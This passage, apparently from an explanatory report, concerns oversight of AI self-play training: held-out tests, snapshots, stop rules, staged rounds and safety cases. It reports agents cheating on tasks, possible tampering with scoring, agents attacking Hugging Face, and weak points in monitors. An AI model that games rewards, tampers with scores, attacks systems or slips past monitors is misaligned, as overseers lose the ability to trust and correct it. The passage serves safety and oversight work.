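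The true number may be higher, since the monitors could only count the cheating they recognised. If they caught half of it, there were 78 cases. The same model produced the flagged runs and reviewed them, so the agent and the reviewer may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent with a stronger drive for reward might tamper with the scoring.

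In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could only write training data and couldn't change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

None of this is mutual training, because Claude's own weights stayed fixed. Claude changed the other model's weights and received only scores in return. For the process to become recursive, the improved model would have to take over as the researcher and train the next one. Chen and colleagues expect progress on alignment to slow as the failures become harder to observe. A 30-minute experiment can reveal flattery, but a failure that appears only after days of work requires much longer tests. They worry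 that ability, which is easier to measure, will improve faster than alignment.

### Held-out tests and saved versions

A held-out test uses questions that the agents never train on, so it can reveal whether a pair has become good only at its own tasks. Chen and colleagues found that gains from optimising for a single benchmark didn't carry over to others, which a test on that benchmark alone would not have shown.

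A held-out test loses value with use. If a team runs it after every round and always keeps the version with the best score, the team is selecting partly for luck and needs a second test that plays no part in the choice. People have to write and check both tests, and replace them once they are too easy for the agents.

Such tests also cover only failures that someone anticipated. Anthropic says in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

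Frozen snapshots are saved copies of both agents from earlier rounds. A team can use them to test whether the latest solver has forgotten old skills or beats only its current partner. If something goes wrong, the team can return to a good version instead of starting again. Storage is affordable for small models. A 7B model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving two of them after each of 200 rounds takes 5.6 terabytes. Comparing every solver with every proposer would take 40,000 pairings, so a team would have to test a sample.

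Snapshots are unlikely to expose a weakness that every version shares, such as KataGo's weakness to the ring attack, so a team also needs a separately trained attacker or another outside test.

### Stop rules and staged rounds

A stop rule states in advance which result will pause training. For a proposer and solver, a sensible rule is to pause if their reward rises while a held-out score falls. Where true answers are available, a growing gap between agreement and accuracy can give an earlier warning. Setting the rule beforehand makes it harder for a team to explain away a bad result after spending a lot of money on the run.

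False alarms are the main drawback. If a harmless round triggers the rule 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 rounds is 87%. Requiring two bad results in a row lowers this to about 2%, if the errors are independent, but a real fault can then spread for another round.

OpenAI introduced a rule of this kind after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, and the wider security work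 has delayed research.

In an hour, the model in the rerun of Absolute Zero, where each step took 163 seconds, would complete about 22 more updates. The rule also depends on monitors that are meant to detect dangerous actions, and they might not flag a solver that was learning wrong answers.

With staged rounds, the loop stops after a fixed amount of training and continues only if someone approves the results. This prevents a bad round from feeding the next one. The review adds a delay, which takes up a larger share of each cycle as training gets faster. If training takes two days and review takes one, making training ten times as fast shortens the cycle from 3 days to 1.2, a speedup of only 2.5 times. Review then takes most of the time, and the team will be tempted to shorten it or to allow more training between reviews.

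Developers can also stage access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used in a limited trial. The model failed in ways earlier tests hadn't covered, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before its release. It also said frontier training should happen without live internet access.

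### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to industries where failures can be deadly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and accepts that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

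A safety case for a self-play loop might include the claim that every training task has a single right answer. The evidence might be that a computer ran each program twice and got the same output. A critic could reply that a program that gives a different output once in 100 runs would pass this check about 98% of the time. The team would then have to run each program more times, exclude programs that use randomness, or show that a few such tasks do no harm.

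*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says OpenAI's guidelines formally assign this critic's role to a member of another team, who must write a dissenting report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered for too long. Runs should also pause if a newly discovered problem undermines the argument they rely on.

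This process can expose missing evidence and undefended assumptions, which a test score can't. It takes skilled staff and slows training, and the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. It also shares the audit's weakness. If neither the authors nor the critic can recognise a fault, a well-argued case may only make everyone more confident.

In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. A company that does this alone may lose ground to competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, describes proposed common rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each agreed level of ability. The first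 check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not say where the first threshold should be or what a company would have to do to pass.
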